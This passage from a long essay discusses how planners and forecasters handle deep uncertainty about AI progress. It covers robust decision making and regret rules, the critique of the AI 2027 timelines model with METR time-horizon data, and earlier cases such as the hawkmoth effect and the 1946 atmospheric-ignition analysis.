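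The supporters' best answer is that the rule of giving untested models no weight is meant for governments that want to restrict people's freedom. A company can buy a safeguard with its own money without anyone else's agreement, but a government that bans open AI models restricts people who may reasonably reject the forecast behind the ban. This defence justifies the rule much better for bans and licences than for public spending on, say, emergency planning.

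How much proof to demand also depends on how strong the claim is. Fisher and Severini place a formidable burden of argument on those who say that AI will inevitably transform society. Someone who says only that it might do so soon has less to prove, and this weaker claim may be enough to justify a modest precaution.

Waiting for a test does little harm if the result will arrive before the decision is due. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations regularly as AI improves, so a government considering rules on self-improving AI could use each new round of results. Governments may not have that opportunity with extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that it may be too late by the time there is concrete evidence.

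## The case for plans that work across many models

A government that can't wait for a test can look for a plan that would work tolerably well whichever model is right. The reasoning behind such plans starts from the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk and uncertainty. He used "risk" for cases where people can attach probabilities to the outcomes, as a casino can with dice, and "uncertainty" for cases where probabilities describe the unknown factors poorly.

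*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which people don't know, or can't agree on, which model describes a system, what probabilities to give its parameters, or how to value the outcomes. Any one of these problems is enough, and planners for advanced AI face all three.

The three researchers worked at RAND, where they helped develop robust decision making, a method for such cases. Planners test a candidate plan in hundreds to millions of simulated futures. A computer searches for futures in which the plan does badly. The planners then amend the plan to handle those futures and repeat the search. When they run out of time or ideas, they decide whether to accept the remaining failures.

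### What the models are for

Planners who use robust decision making want a model that produces a wide variety of difficulties for a plan to survive. Lempert and colleagues call such a model a scenario generator, to distinguish it from one meant to give a forecaster the right answer. A planner can test a plan against all six of the curves that titotal fitted to the same data, whereas a forecaster has to choose among them or pool them.

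When a plan has to work across many models, leaving out a possible future is a worse mistake than including an impossible one. Planners waste some effort on an impossible future, but they can remove it later. If they leave out a future that then happens, the plan may fail without warning. Lempert and colleagues therefore advise planners to include doubtful cases at first.

The method avoids one of the errors of model-land because it doesn't require treating the share of simulated futures in which something happens as its real probability. It still relies on at least one simulated future being close enough to the real one. Lempert and colleagues thought this likely if the collection was diverse enough, but nobody can check that beforehand.

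### Choosing by regret

Lempert and colleagues compared plans by their regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best available plan would have done. The table gives invented payoffs for three plans, with regrets in brackets. Plan A is to prepare for the technology at full speed, B is to carry on almost as usual, and C is to prepare moderately.

| Plan | Technology comes early | Comes late | Never comes | Largest regret |
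|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 (0) | 2 (6) | −6 (12) | 12 |
| B | −5 (15) | 8 (0) | 6 (0) | 15 |
| C | 6 (4) | 6 (2) | 3 (3) | 4 |

If the technology never comes, for example, the best plan is B, which yields 6. Plan A yields −6, so its regret is 12. The minimax regret rule, which goes back to the statistician L. J. Savage, is to choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest. That plan is C, although it isn't the best in any of the three worlds.

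An older and simpler rule, max-min, chooses the plan whose worst payoff is highest. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, a 2025 paper on models that combine the climate and the economy, describes max-min decisions as often too conservative. Suppose a fourth plan paid 4 in every world. Max-min would prefer it to C, whose worst payoff is 3, even though C pays 2 more if the technology comes early or late and only 1 less if it never comes. The fourth plan's largest regret is 6, so minimax regret would still choose C.

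Neither rule uses probabilities, but rough ones are a useful check. Let p be the chance that the technology comes early, and split the remaining probability equally between "late" and "never". The expected values are then:

- Plan A: 12p − 2
- Plan B: 7 − 12p
- Plan C: 4.5 + 1.5p

If the remaining probability is split equally, C has the highest expected value when p is between about 19% and 62%. However it is split, C is still the best choice when p is between about 22% and 50%. Two forecasters who put the chance of early arrival at 25% and 45% therefore have no reason to disagree about the plan, even though they disagree a good deal about the technology.

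Planners can also combine averaging with minimax regret. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) averages over uncertain parameters in climate-economy models, but applies minimax regret across the competing model structures. As the title indicates, accounting for uncertainty about model structure favoured faster emissions cuts.

### Where the regret rule goes wrong

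Minimax regret doesn't depend on how likely each world is. If early arrival had only a 1% chance, B would be worth about 6.9 on average and C about 4.5, but the rule would still select C. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can be too sensitive to improbable disasters.

The choice can also depend on a plan that nobody adopts. If we add a gamble with a payoff of 30 if the technology comes early and −20 otherwise, the best payoff in the early world becomes 30, which raises C's largest regret to 24 and A's to 20. The gamble's largest regret is 28, so the rule now selects A instead of C. Anyone who can add options to the list can therefore influence the result.

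Lempert and colleagues also warn that people in a group can manipulate the rule by lying about the weight they give to different futures. For these reasons, they used regret to find where plans failed, not to make the final decision, and left people to judge how much those failures mattered.

### A plan with a safety valve

Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the method on a century of economic growth and pollution. They used a simple model and made no policy recommendations. The outcome depended heavily on whether pollution per unit of output fell faster than the economy grew. They scored each plan on four measures of human welfare, because people disagree about how much weight to give the environment and about whether to count the whole world or only the richer countries.

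They began with 16 fixed plans. One did nothing, and each of the others sped up the fall in pollution by a set amount. A plan called Slight Speed-Up did well on all four measures in three scenarios modelled on those of an environmental research group, but it failed badly in futures that differed only a little from one of those scenarios. Someone who had tested it only on the three scenarios would have thought it safe.

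Every fixed plan failed in at least one future. Modest plans did too little where growth outpaced cleaner technology, and ambitious ones wasted money where pollution was falling anyway. The researchers then tried plans that adjust to events, including one that set a pollution target for 2010 and required governments to meet it whatever the cost. The computer found a future in which reducing pollution in poorer countries cost about ten times as much as past experience suggested, and meeting the target wrecked their economies.

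The next version, Safety Valve, kept the target but relaxed it if the annual cost went above 1% of a region's output. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) recommended the same device for climate policy, to make sure emissions fall without the cuts becoming too expensive.

The Safety Valve plan had high regret in only 51 of 2,278 simulated futures. Lempert and colleagues found that the plan that did best in those 51 had looser targets, which governments had to meet regardless of cost. They calculated that this plan would be the better choice only if each of the 51 futures were nearly ten times as likely as each of the others, which would give the 51 a combined probability of about 18%.

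The planners found a good plan first and then used its weaknesses to identify which probability they needed to think about, whereas a forecaster usually estimates probabilities before looking for the best plan. People who could never agree on the probability of those 51 futures might still agree that it was below 18%.

Lempert and colleagues also asked others at RAND to invent surprises that might defeat the plan. They suggested a sudden technological advance, a global epidemic, and a generation that lives in a virtual world and cares about nothing its ancestors valued. Modelling these meant changing the model's structure as well as its parameters. Safety Valve did slightly worse in some cases, but the surprises gave little reason to abandon it. This is a tougher test than varying only the parameters, though it covers only surprises that the people asked could think of.

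### Using a range of probabilities

A different proposal starts from futures that nobody can think of. A person's credence in a claim is how likely they think it is, expressed as a probability. An imprecise credence is a set of probabilities instead of a single one, often a range such as 25% to 55%.

Anthony DiGiovanni (2025) argues for this approach in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*. People comparing two plans can't list every future in detail, so they group futures into broad outcomes, such as "AI development goes well". The value of that outcome depends on the detailed futures within it, many of which nobody has thought of. In 1900, someone weighing up the motor car might have considered road deaths and cheaper travel, but probably not suburbs designed around driving.

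A forecaster could cover these unknown futures with a single estimate, like the fallback in Ord and colleagues' formula. DiGiovanni thinks any particular number would be arbitrary. He would instead calculate a plan's expected value under every plausible way of valuing the broad outcomes, which gives a range.

DiGiovanni gave a rule for choosing between plans with such ranges in the discussion below titotal's critique of *AI 2027*. One plan is better than another only if it has the higher expected value for every probability in the range. If neither does, either is permissible. The next table applies this rule to plans A, B and C, again splitting the remaining probability equally.

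| Range for the chance of early arrival | Permissible plans |
|---|---|
| 25% to 55% | C |
| 25% to 70% | A or C |
| 10% to 70% | A, B or C |

A range can therefore settle the choice, narrow it or leave it open. Under minimax regret, we would choose C in every row, but DiGiovanni's rule gives no reason to prefer C in the last row, because B is better than C at 10% and A is better than C at 70%.

### Lifland, Greenblatt and DiGiovanni

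DiGiovanni had joined the discussion in June 2025 to ask why Lifland used precise probability distributions for intuitive adjustments. Lifland doubted that people could choose robust plans without some idea of the likelihoods, and wanted to know what chance titotal gave human-level AI by 2030.

The worked example partly supports Lifland. Planners who compare B and C by expected value have to decide whether the chance of early arrival is above or below 19%. Even under the regret rule, they have to decide which worlds are plausible enough to include in the table. But they need much less than a full probability distribution over dates to make these judgements, and they might make them without trusting any model of AI progress very far.

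Ryan Greenblatt's more basic objection was that almost any range meant to cover all plausible beliefs would stretch from nearly 0 to nearly 1, which is too wide to guide a decision. In the example, a range that wide leaves all three plans permissible. He suspected that people avoid this result by ignoring speculative considerations, such as the very long-run future, until they can decide something, which seemed ad hoc to him.

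Greenblatt preferred to act on a best estimate that already allows for the model being wrong. He expected this to discourage plans with a large downside, even without ranges. It does so in the example, where a forecaster whose best estimate is 40% values A at 2.8, B at 2.2 and C at 5.1, and chooses the same moderate plan as someone using the regret rule.

DiGiovanni answered that ranges need not be nearly so wide. Beliefs about everyday matters are only slightly imprecise, because people have plenty of evidence about them. He also denied that his rule requires people to do nothing when it can't rank their options, since doing nothing is one of the options and has no special status.

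He said that anyone trying impartially to do the most good for everyone affected has to consider the long-run future. People who act from self-interest, concern for those close to them or a sense of duty don't have to, because the long-run future has no bearing on those reasons. For example, a hungry person can decide to eat without first working out the effect on future centuries.

This is a good answer for plans with limited aims. A government that wants to protect jobs over the next ten years has evidence about AI progress and past unemployment, which should rule out the most extreme probabilities. It would still have to choose where the range ends, with no particular reason to pick 25% over 24%. The exact endpoint matters only if the decision changes somewhere near it.

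DiGiovanni seems to agree with Greenblatt that the ranges don't settle which plan is best for everyone in the long run, since his essay concludes that impartial altruists have no reason to choose one plan over another on those grounds. Greenblatt would act on a best guess anyway. DiGiovanni replied that if nothing favours one number over another, picking one doesn't create a reason to act on it, and he asked for a positive argument for precise credences. The case for best guesses is strongest where people can find out whether they work, which nobody can do for the distant future.

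### Recent uses in AI policy

*Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND study, applied robust decision making to automation. It tested 81 packages of incentives and disincentives in thousands of simulated futures, which differed in how fast automation spread and how much it raised productivity, among other things. It distinguished automation that replaces human labour from improvements to work that machines already do.

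All the best packages included strong incentives for improving existing automation, whether the aim was growth or limiting inequality. Whether governments should also encourage the replacement of human labour depended mainly on how hard new tasks were to automate and how quickly automation spread without help. Sytsma suggested that policymakers might moderately restrain this replacement, particularly if they wanted to keep growth at its historical rate while managing inequality.

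This shows a government which facts to watch. But every future in the study came from one economic model with different parameters, so an error in the model's structure could affect all of them. Sytsma also measured robustness partly by the share of futures in which a package met its goal, and that share depends on which parameter values the researcher samples. The result is robust to uncertainty about the parameters, but it would be more convincing if someone repeated the analysis with a different model.

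Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes a simpler exercise. In July 2026, 46 people from AI companies, unions, civil society and international organisations met in Washington to look for policies that would be worth starting that year whichever of two scenarios for 2030 came true. In the slow scenario, workers lose hours and their earnings become less steady. In the fast one, jobs disappear faster than new ones appear.

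Participants disagreed about how likely each scenario was, but they could still vote on the same proposals. Those discussing the United States gave the most support to measures such as taxes on wealth from AI, broader unemployment insurance and more training. In the global discussions, many thought training would be most useful in the slow scenario and leaned towards public investment and social protection in the fast one. Many participants worried that the proposals were too small for the fast scenario, so a policy that people favour in both futures may still be inadequate in one of them. The proposals were also considered in only two scenarios, fewer than the three that Slight Speed-Up passed.

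Some workshop groups wanted triggers that would expand unemployment insurance automatically, much as Safety Valve relaxes its target when costs rise. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) likewise recommends rules that respond quickly to changing conditions, and regulators with the resources to act early. Others at the workshop objected that governments have prepared for such events only after a crisis forced them to. If they are right, planners can't count on the adjustments that made Safety Valve more robust than the fixed plans.

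## Whether the data or the choice of equation decides the forecast

Planners can put off choosing a growth curve by testing a plan against several, but forecasters who publish a date have to choose. When measurements are few, that choice may affect the date more than the measurements do. The *AI 2027* timelines model that titotal criticised is an example.

The April 2025 model forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. The simpler of its two versions extrapolated METR's time horizon at 80% success, starting from 15 minutes. Its forecasters gave a 40% to 45% probability to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. They gave 45% to 50% to doublings at fixed intervals and 10% to slower growth.

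### A curve that reaches infinity

Many equations describe superexponential growth. In the one that the forecasters chose, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first takes T months, the next two take 0.9T and 0.81T, and the total is:

time for n doublings = T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1

As n increases, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total time for all the doublings can never exceed 10T. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the limit is 45 months, and counting from spring 2025, the time horizon grows past every finite length by about the end of 2028. When titotal used the equation to calculate the time horizon in 2030, the result was a negative number with an imaginary part.

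The horizon takes about 73 months to grow from 15 minutes to ten years if every doubling takes 4.5 months, and about 37 months if each doubling is shorter than the last.

If the AI of 2025 could manage only tasks of 15 nanoseconds, it would be another 36 doublings behind. Those doublings would add 161 months to the forecast if the doubling time were fixed, but only eight months on the superexponential curve, where any number of doublings takes less than 45 months in total. The table shows how the result depends on the assumed reduction in doubling time, with the first doubling always taking 4.5 months.

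| Reduction per doubling | Longest possible wait | Wait for a ten-year horizon, from 15 minutes | The same, from 15 nanoseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 73 months | 234 months |
| 5% | 90 months | 51 months | 84 months |
| 10% | 45 months | 37 months | 45 months |
| 15% | 30 months | 28 months | 30 months |

When a Reddit user tried the nanosecond start in the full simulation, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026. The median moved to 2035, presumably because the runs with fixed doublings took much longer.

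The nanosecond test is a little unfair because the forecasters meant their equation to describe only growth from 2025 onwards, when AI could already do tasks of several minutes. The measured horizon has little influence within that range either. Doubling it from 15 to 30 minutes brings the ten-year date forward by less than a month, while changing the reduction from 10% to 5% delays the date by 14 months. The first version of the model used 10% in every superexponential run, and the write-up didn't explain why. Lifland later replaced the single value with a range.

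A commenter on the critique noticed that, because of the model's structure, a forecaster who widened the range of doubling times to express more doubt could move the median date earlier. Suppose 45% of the runs are superexponential and nearly all of them finish before the rest. The median then falls about a ninth of the way into the runs with fixed doubling times, among the fastest of them, and widening the range makes those fast runs faster still.

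### Curves that fit the same data

At the time, METR had measured the horizons of only 11 AIs. titotal fitted two equations to them, each with three adjustable parameters. One was the superexponential curve, in which the first doubling takes 4.6 months and each later doubling takes 8.4% less time than the one before. In the other, growth speeds up steadily but never becomes infinite. Both fit the data closely and almost equally well. For 2030, the first gives an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months.

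titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible story about which measurements to trust. The dates below are when each would reach the two horizons that the *AI 2027* forecasters had chosen for a superhuman coder.

| Curve | Assumption | Six weeks | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperexponential | Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027* | Each takes 10% less, and AI also speeds up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
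| New normal | The fast growth of 2024–2025 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Steady acceleration | The second three-parameter curve | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Long-run trend | METR's fixed doublings since 2019 | 2031 | 2035 |
| Last gasp | Growth levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

titotal endorsed none of these and did not think them equally likely. The 10-hour ceiling was arbitrary. As METR explains, the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce wildly different ceilings.

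METR used a simple equation in which the horizon doubles at fixed intervals. It found that this fitted the horizons of AIs released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. This counts against that particular hyperbola but not against every curve that reaches infinity, since titotal's fitted superexponential curve also does so and matched the data well.

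The unit of measurement can also make steady progress look like acceleration. Fithian found that difficulty barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so an AI that improves at a steady rate would move through that range quickly on METR's scale and then seem to slow down. A forecaster who fitted a curve while the horizon was in that range might mistake an effect of the scale for a general pattern of growth.

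### Running the model backwards

The *AI 2027* model had a second source of acceleration, the assumption that AI would increasingly speed up AI research. Every run included it, so even those labelled "exponential" grew superexponentially. In the more complicated version of the model, removing this assumption delayed Lifland's median by four years.

The equation multiplied the speed of research on algorithms by a constant factor for each equal step towards a superhuman coder. titotal tested it by running it backwards. Because the equation has research speeding up sharply over the next few years, it also has research moving much more slowly a few years ago. The model implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, but Lifland's colleague had estimated, in an appendix to the same forecast, that AI tools had sped up progress on algorithms by only 3% to 30%.

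The forecasters had set the present speed at about 1.1 to match that estimate, without noticing that the equation also lowered the speed in 2022. According to titotal's calculation, they could have got both years right only by assuming a speed of 1.17 when the superhuman coder arrived, which is hardly any acceleration.

A commenter proposed adding the contributions of people and AI instead. Suppose people contribute 1 unit of progress a month and AI now adds 0.1. AI's contribution was close to zero in 2022, while people's was still 1, so progress today is about 10% faster than it was then, which is within the colleague's range. AI's contribution can still grow as quickly as before in future years. The backtest exposed a fault in the equation, but it didn't show that AI won't speed up research.

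When titotal combined the two sources of acceleration, the median superexponential curve also missed METR's past measurements badly. This doesn't necessarily rule out the curve if growth changed recently, as some forecasters believe. But those forecasters then can't use the older measurements as evidence for their equation.

### A benchmark fit that the simulation ignored

The more complicated version, which Lifland preferred, began with RE-Bench, METR's test of research engineering. The forecasters fitted an S-curve to AI scores to estimate when AI would reach 1.5, their figure for the best human performance. They assumed a ceiling of 2.0 and reported that ceilings between 1.75 and 2.25 made little difference, but all of those are above 1.5, and with a ceiling of 1.4 the curve would never reach 1.5.

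titotal let the data choose the ceiling and got a curve that had almost levelled off already. Lifland objected that this curve stopped at 0.5, although METR's reference solutions score 1.0, so it could not be right. That is a good reason to reject titotal's ceiling. It also means that the forecasters' knowledge of the test determined the ceiling, since the scores alone pointed elsewhere.

The simulation did not use the fitted curve, which gave an 80% range of early 2026 to early 2027 for reaching the target. It used ranges set by hand, which were September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and August 2025 to November 2026 for his colleague. Lifland said that the fit had informed these ranges and that forecasters should be free to adjust for things a curve leaves out. titotal first called the write-up false on this point, but withdrew the word after finding the hand-set ranges in one of its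 tables. titotal still thought the write-up misled readers.

Lifland's defence of judgement is reasonable, but new RE-Bench scores would not have changed the forecast unless the forecasters chose to enter different numbers. A reader who saw the S-curve in the write-up could easily have thought that new scores would change the forecast by themselves.

### Why Lifland kept superexponential growth

Lifland agreed that RE-Bench might not belong in the model, and that the write-up should have made clear that the "exponential" runs accelerated too. He also explained that the curve in the graph the group had promoted on social media used a 15% reduction instead of the model's 10%. He had chosen 15% so that the curve would reach a superhuman coder at roughly the right time for the story. A reader who then saw new AIs land on the curve would have given the model credit, even though the match was little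 evidence of the model's accuracy.

Lifland kept superexponential growth, for which he had a conceptual argument. Someone who can carry out a 100-year project has probably learned most of what a 1,000-year project requires, whereas a ten-day task may need skills that a one-day task doesn't. The original write-up guessed that going from one week to one year was about half as hard as going from one hour to one week. Each step is five or six doublings, and 0.9⁶ is about 0.53, so a 10% reduction per doubling agrees with that guess. The 10% figure has no firmer basis than the guess, and Lifland conceded that the choice of function was fairly arbitrary.

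titotal doubted that the guess was true even of people. An amateur can often finish a week-long job by following tutorials, but a year-long one may require years of experience, and an AI has far fewer long examples to learn from. titotal also pointed out that late in the curve, the horizon grows from 1,000 years of work to 10,000 in about five weeks. People who take on much longer projects learn as they go, but an AI would need new training, which usually takes longer than five weeks.

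Another argument in the write-up was that a superhuman AI should have an infinite time horizon, since it would do at least as well as people on tasks of any length. The forecasters didn't fully endorse this, because METR measures the AI's success rate, which can keep falling as tasks get longer even if people do worse than the AI.

An infinite horizon makes sense under a different definition. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* compares an AI's success rate with that of the people METR paid, and defines the horizon as the task length at which the two are equal. This gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 444 billion minutes, which falls to 35.9 minutes if better-motivated people would have done about twice as well on the longest tasks. That one assumption changes the horizon by a factor of 12 billion, so a forecaster can't extrapolate from this measure.

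In his updated model of June 2025, Lifland put the chance that growth would eventually become superexponential at about 90%, often after a period of doubling at a fixed rate. He reasoned that the conceptual argument for superexponential growth is stronger for long tasks. The median forecasts for a superhuman coder moved to 2029 and 2030, with a 25% to 40% chance of one by the end of 2027. Delayed acceleration fits the argument better but is harder to test, because the measurements so far would look the same whether or not the acceleration was coming.

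New data moved the forecasts in 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because one AI, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. That reduction equals 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate.

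In April the forecasters still called the time horizon the best single piece of evidence about automated coding. By August they doubted that any finite horizon would work as a threshold, so they had added coding uplift and revenue. These measures are closer to the milestone, but the forecasters still have to choose how to model the growth of each one.

### METR's measurements up to November 2026

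The two fastest of titotal's six curves predicted a six-week horizon by the middle of 2026, which was wrong. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports METR's November finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

The others are harder to compare because titotal's curves use 80% success, while METR's headline figures usually use 50%. GPT-5's horizon at 80% was about a fifth of its horizon at 50%. METR's first figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were 63 minutes at 80% and 14.5 hours at 50%, a factor of 14. At these ratios, a horizon of a 40-hour week at 50% would correspond to between 3 and 7 hours at 80%.

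If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months from there, it will reach six weeks in mid to late 2028 and ten years during 2030. These dates fall between the "new normal" and "steady acceleration" curves. If the reported week already refers to 80% success, the dates are about September 2027 and mid-2029, very close to the "new normal" curve.

METR's long-run trend looks too slow. At seven months per doubling, 15 minutes in spring 2025 would have grown to only 1.8 hours. The "last gasp" curve also looks doubtful, since growth should slow well before it reaches a ceiling. But anyone who expects a stall can raise the ceiling from 10 hours to 1,000, and that curve would still fit the measurements so far.

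These results don't settle whether growth is superexponential. *AI 2027*'s curve failed when it used one forecaster's parameters and also assumed that AI research would speed up. The two main equations give the following horizons at 80% success if research doesn't speed up and the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

| | November 2026 | November 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed doublings | 5 hours | 35 hours |
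| Each doubling 10% shorter | 12 hours | 880 hours |
| Ratio | 2 | 25 |

The current gap between the two equations is smaller than the likely measurement error. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon. The doubling time doesn't separate the equations either. It should now be 4.5 months under the first and about 2.5 under the second, and the reported 3.6 is roughly halfway between. Another year of data could distinguish them, if METR can measure horizons of hundreds of hours.

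METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) more than doubled the number of tasks lasting eight hours or longer, but only to 31. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) warns that the results become more sensitive to the method of analysis as AIs succeed at most of the available tasks. METR's correction in March 2026, for instance, affected recent AIs more than older ones, so it changed the shape of the curve at its most recent end, where forecasters look for acceleration.

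The history of doubling times could also show either a steady acceleration or a single jump blurred by noise. Greenblatt put the doubling time at 185 days for 2024, between the 210 days of the longer record and the 135 days of 2025, and the 3.6-month figure is about 110 days. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* favours something closer to a jump, since several measures sped up around the time that companies released the first reasoning models in 2024. It adds that the change may be smaller for tasks whose answers are hard to check.

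Evidence about causes may help more than further curve fitting. METR credits AI's work on research with most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further speed-up, according to Mowshowitz. If that is right, it supports some form of acceleration, though not the 10% rule in particular.

### Small errors in chaotic systems

Two growth curves that agree today may take years to separate, but two nearly identical equations for a chaotic system can diverge within a few steps. This is called the hawkmoth effect. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) argued in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* that in such a system, even a slight error in the form of the equation can ruin a model's probabilities as well as its single best guess. They demonstrated this with an imaginary pond of fish.

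Let r be the number of fish as a share of the most the pond can hold. A forecaster believes that next week's value will be:

4r(1 − r)

The true rule is:

0.9 × 4r(1 − r) + 0.1 × 3.2r(1 − 2r² + r³)

Over a single week, the forecaster's equation and the true rule never differ by more than 0.005. If the pond starts 30% full, they stay within three percentage points of each other for six weeks. By week ten, however, the pond is 4% full under the forecaster's equation and 35% full under the true rule.

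The first count of fish may be slightly off, so the forecaster runs the equation from 1,024 possible starting values and turns the results into probabilities. With the true equation, this method would give useful forecasts even though the system is chaotic. With the wrong equation, the probabilities were still roughly right after four weeks, but after eight they barely overlapped with the true ones. Frigg and colleagues repeated the exercise from 2,048 random starting points. After eight weeks, the forecaster's probabilities were close to the true ones in only about a quarter of cases, and in almost half they were as far off as in the first example.

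Even the four-week forecasts were less reliable than they looked. In a second experiment, the forecaster opened a casino and used these forecasts to set the odds. Nine gamblers, who knew no more than the casino, each bet 10% of their money every round on outcomes whose odds fell in a particular range. In the first run, seven of the nine had at least ten times their original money after 2,500 rounds. When the researchers gave the casino £1 million and repeated the game from 2,048 starting points, it went bankrupt within 40 rounds every time.

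Frigg and colleagues thought that such failures were probably common. A system is structurally stable if a small change in its equations changes its behaviour only slightly, and mathematicians have shown that many systems with more than two dimensions lack this property. Frigg and colleagues therefore wanted anyone who predicts with a nonlinear model, one whose outputs aren't proportional to its inputs, to show first that the model is structurally stable. They acknowledged knowing of no rigorous proof that instability leads to misleading probabilities.

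In *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments* (2016), the philosophers Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin objected to using this argument against climate models and questioned whether it could discredit such a broad range of models. *Missing the Forest for the Fish* (2022) describes it as an argument by analogy, which is stronger the more closely a model resembles the pond. The fish forecast is for one particular week, whereas a climate projection is for typical conditions over decades, which depend little on the exact starting state of the atmosphere.

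The pond example gives this reply some support. When Frigg and colleagues ran it for 16 and 32 weeks, the two sets of probabilities became more alike again, because both settled towards the pond's long-run pattern. They answered that this might not happen in other systems.

Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, challenged the mathematics. In the butterfly effect, almost every nearby starting point quickly leads to a different outcome. Nobody has an equally natural way to define "almost every" nearby equation, so an unstable model may still give good forecasts after most small changes to its equations. They reported that small changes to climate models usually have small effects, but accepted that there are exceptions. Seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, one leading weather model accurately predicted the landfall, while another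 predicted that the storm would head out to sea. They concluded that modellers have to examine the evidence case by case.

Frigg and Smith have since replied that these criticisms fail. The pond example does show that an equation can be very close to the truth and still give disastrous probabilities. But Nabergall and colleagues have the stronger argument about how often this happens, because one example and an unproved generalisation can't show that most nonlinear models are useless.

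### Checking a model's structure

A tiny change to the pond model's fish equation completely changes the forecast, whereas an enormous change in the measured horizon barely moves the date predicted by the superexponential curve in *AI 2027*. A good fit to past data would not reveal either problem, but forecasters can check for both before they publish.

The quickest check is to change the starting point by a large amount. If the AI of 2025 were billions of times weaker, a forecast that relied on its measured ability should change a lot. The forecast does change that much with fixed doublings, but not with the 10% rule. For a chaotic model, the forecaster should also try very small changes to the equation.

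A backtest takes more work and catches different errors. The research speed-up looked sensible for the years after 2025, and its fault appeared only when titotal ran it back to 2022. Passing a backtest is weaker evidence if the forecaster used the same data to choose the equation. A harder test would be to fit the model to AIs released before 2024 and compare its predictions with later ones. The long-run trend of one doubling every seven months would have done badly on that test, although it passes the starting-point check.

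Comparing forecasts from different equations shows which questions we can answer from the data. The next table compares the two main equations for four targets at 80% success. Both again start from 15 minutes, and the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

| Target horizon | Fixed doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 27 months | 21 months | 6 months |
| Six weeks | 45 months | 29 months | 16 months |
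| Ten years | 73 months | 37 months | 36 months |
| 1,000 years | 103 months | 41 months | 62 months |

Either equation can predict when AI will manage two-day tasks with an error of only a few months. In a ten-year forecast, the choice of equation matters about as much as whether the doubling time is 4.5 or 7 months, and the data available in 2025 could not settle which equation to use.

Swapping equations will understate the range of forecasts unless the set includes some that the forecaster finds unlikely, such as one that levels off. Even then, the swap can't reveal a mistake that every equation shares. All six of titotal's curves extrapolate METR's time horizon, so if performance on long software tasks is a poor guide to research ability, all six could fit the measurements and still give the wrong date for a superhuman coder.

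## How earlier models of new technologies turned out

Only events can expose a mistake that every available model shares. In the last century, physicists and engineers had to estimate what an atomic bomb, a hydrogen bomb, a nuclear power station and a reusable spacecraft would do before there was any record to check. We can now compare their estimates with what happened.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

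In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller warned colleagues in Berkeley that an atomic bomb might set the air on fire. The explosion would heat nitrogen, the main ingredient of air, until its nuclei fused. The energy released might then heat the next layer of air, and so on around the world. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at the Los Alamos laboratory, thought this very unlikely (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). But physicists could not rule it out, because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

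Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a classified report in August 1946, a year after the first bomb test. For each temperature, they compared the rate at which fusion supplies energy with the rate at which hot electrons lose it as X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. A fire can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than the electrons lose it. The wartime reasoning was probably similar.

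The three physicists didn't know the fusion rate, so they assumed one that was almost certainly too high. In their most extreme version, two nitrogen nuclei fused whenever they came close enough to touch. They also assumed that each fusion released as much energy as the most energetic of the likely reactions, and that all of it stayed in the heated air.

Even then, the energy loss always exceeded the supply. The ratio was lowest at a little over 100 billion degrees, where the loss was about 1.6 times the supply. Supply is proportional to the fusion rate, so if the true rate was a tenth of the assumed one, the loss at that temperature was actually about 16 times the supply. By the physicists' figures, heating a large enough ball of air to 100 billion degrees would require completely fissioning more than 1,000 tonnes of bomb material. The first bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

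The physicists left out one factor that would have widened the margin of safety in this comparison. In a large volume of hot air, X-rays collide with electrons on their way out and carry off extra energy. But the physicists could not show that every omission had this effect. They conceded that some more complicated form of burning might keep itself going, and asked for further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

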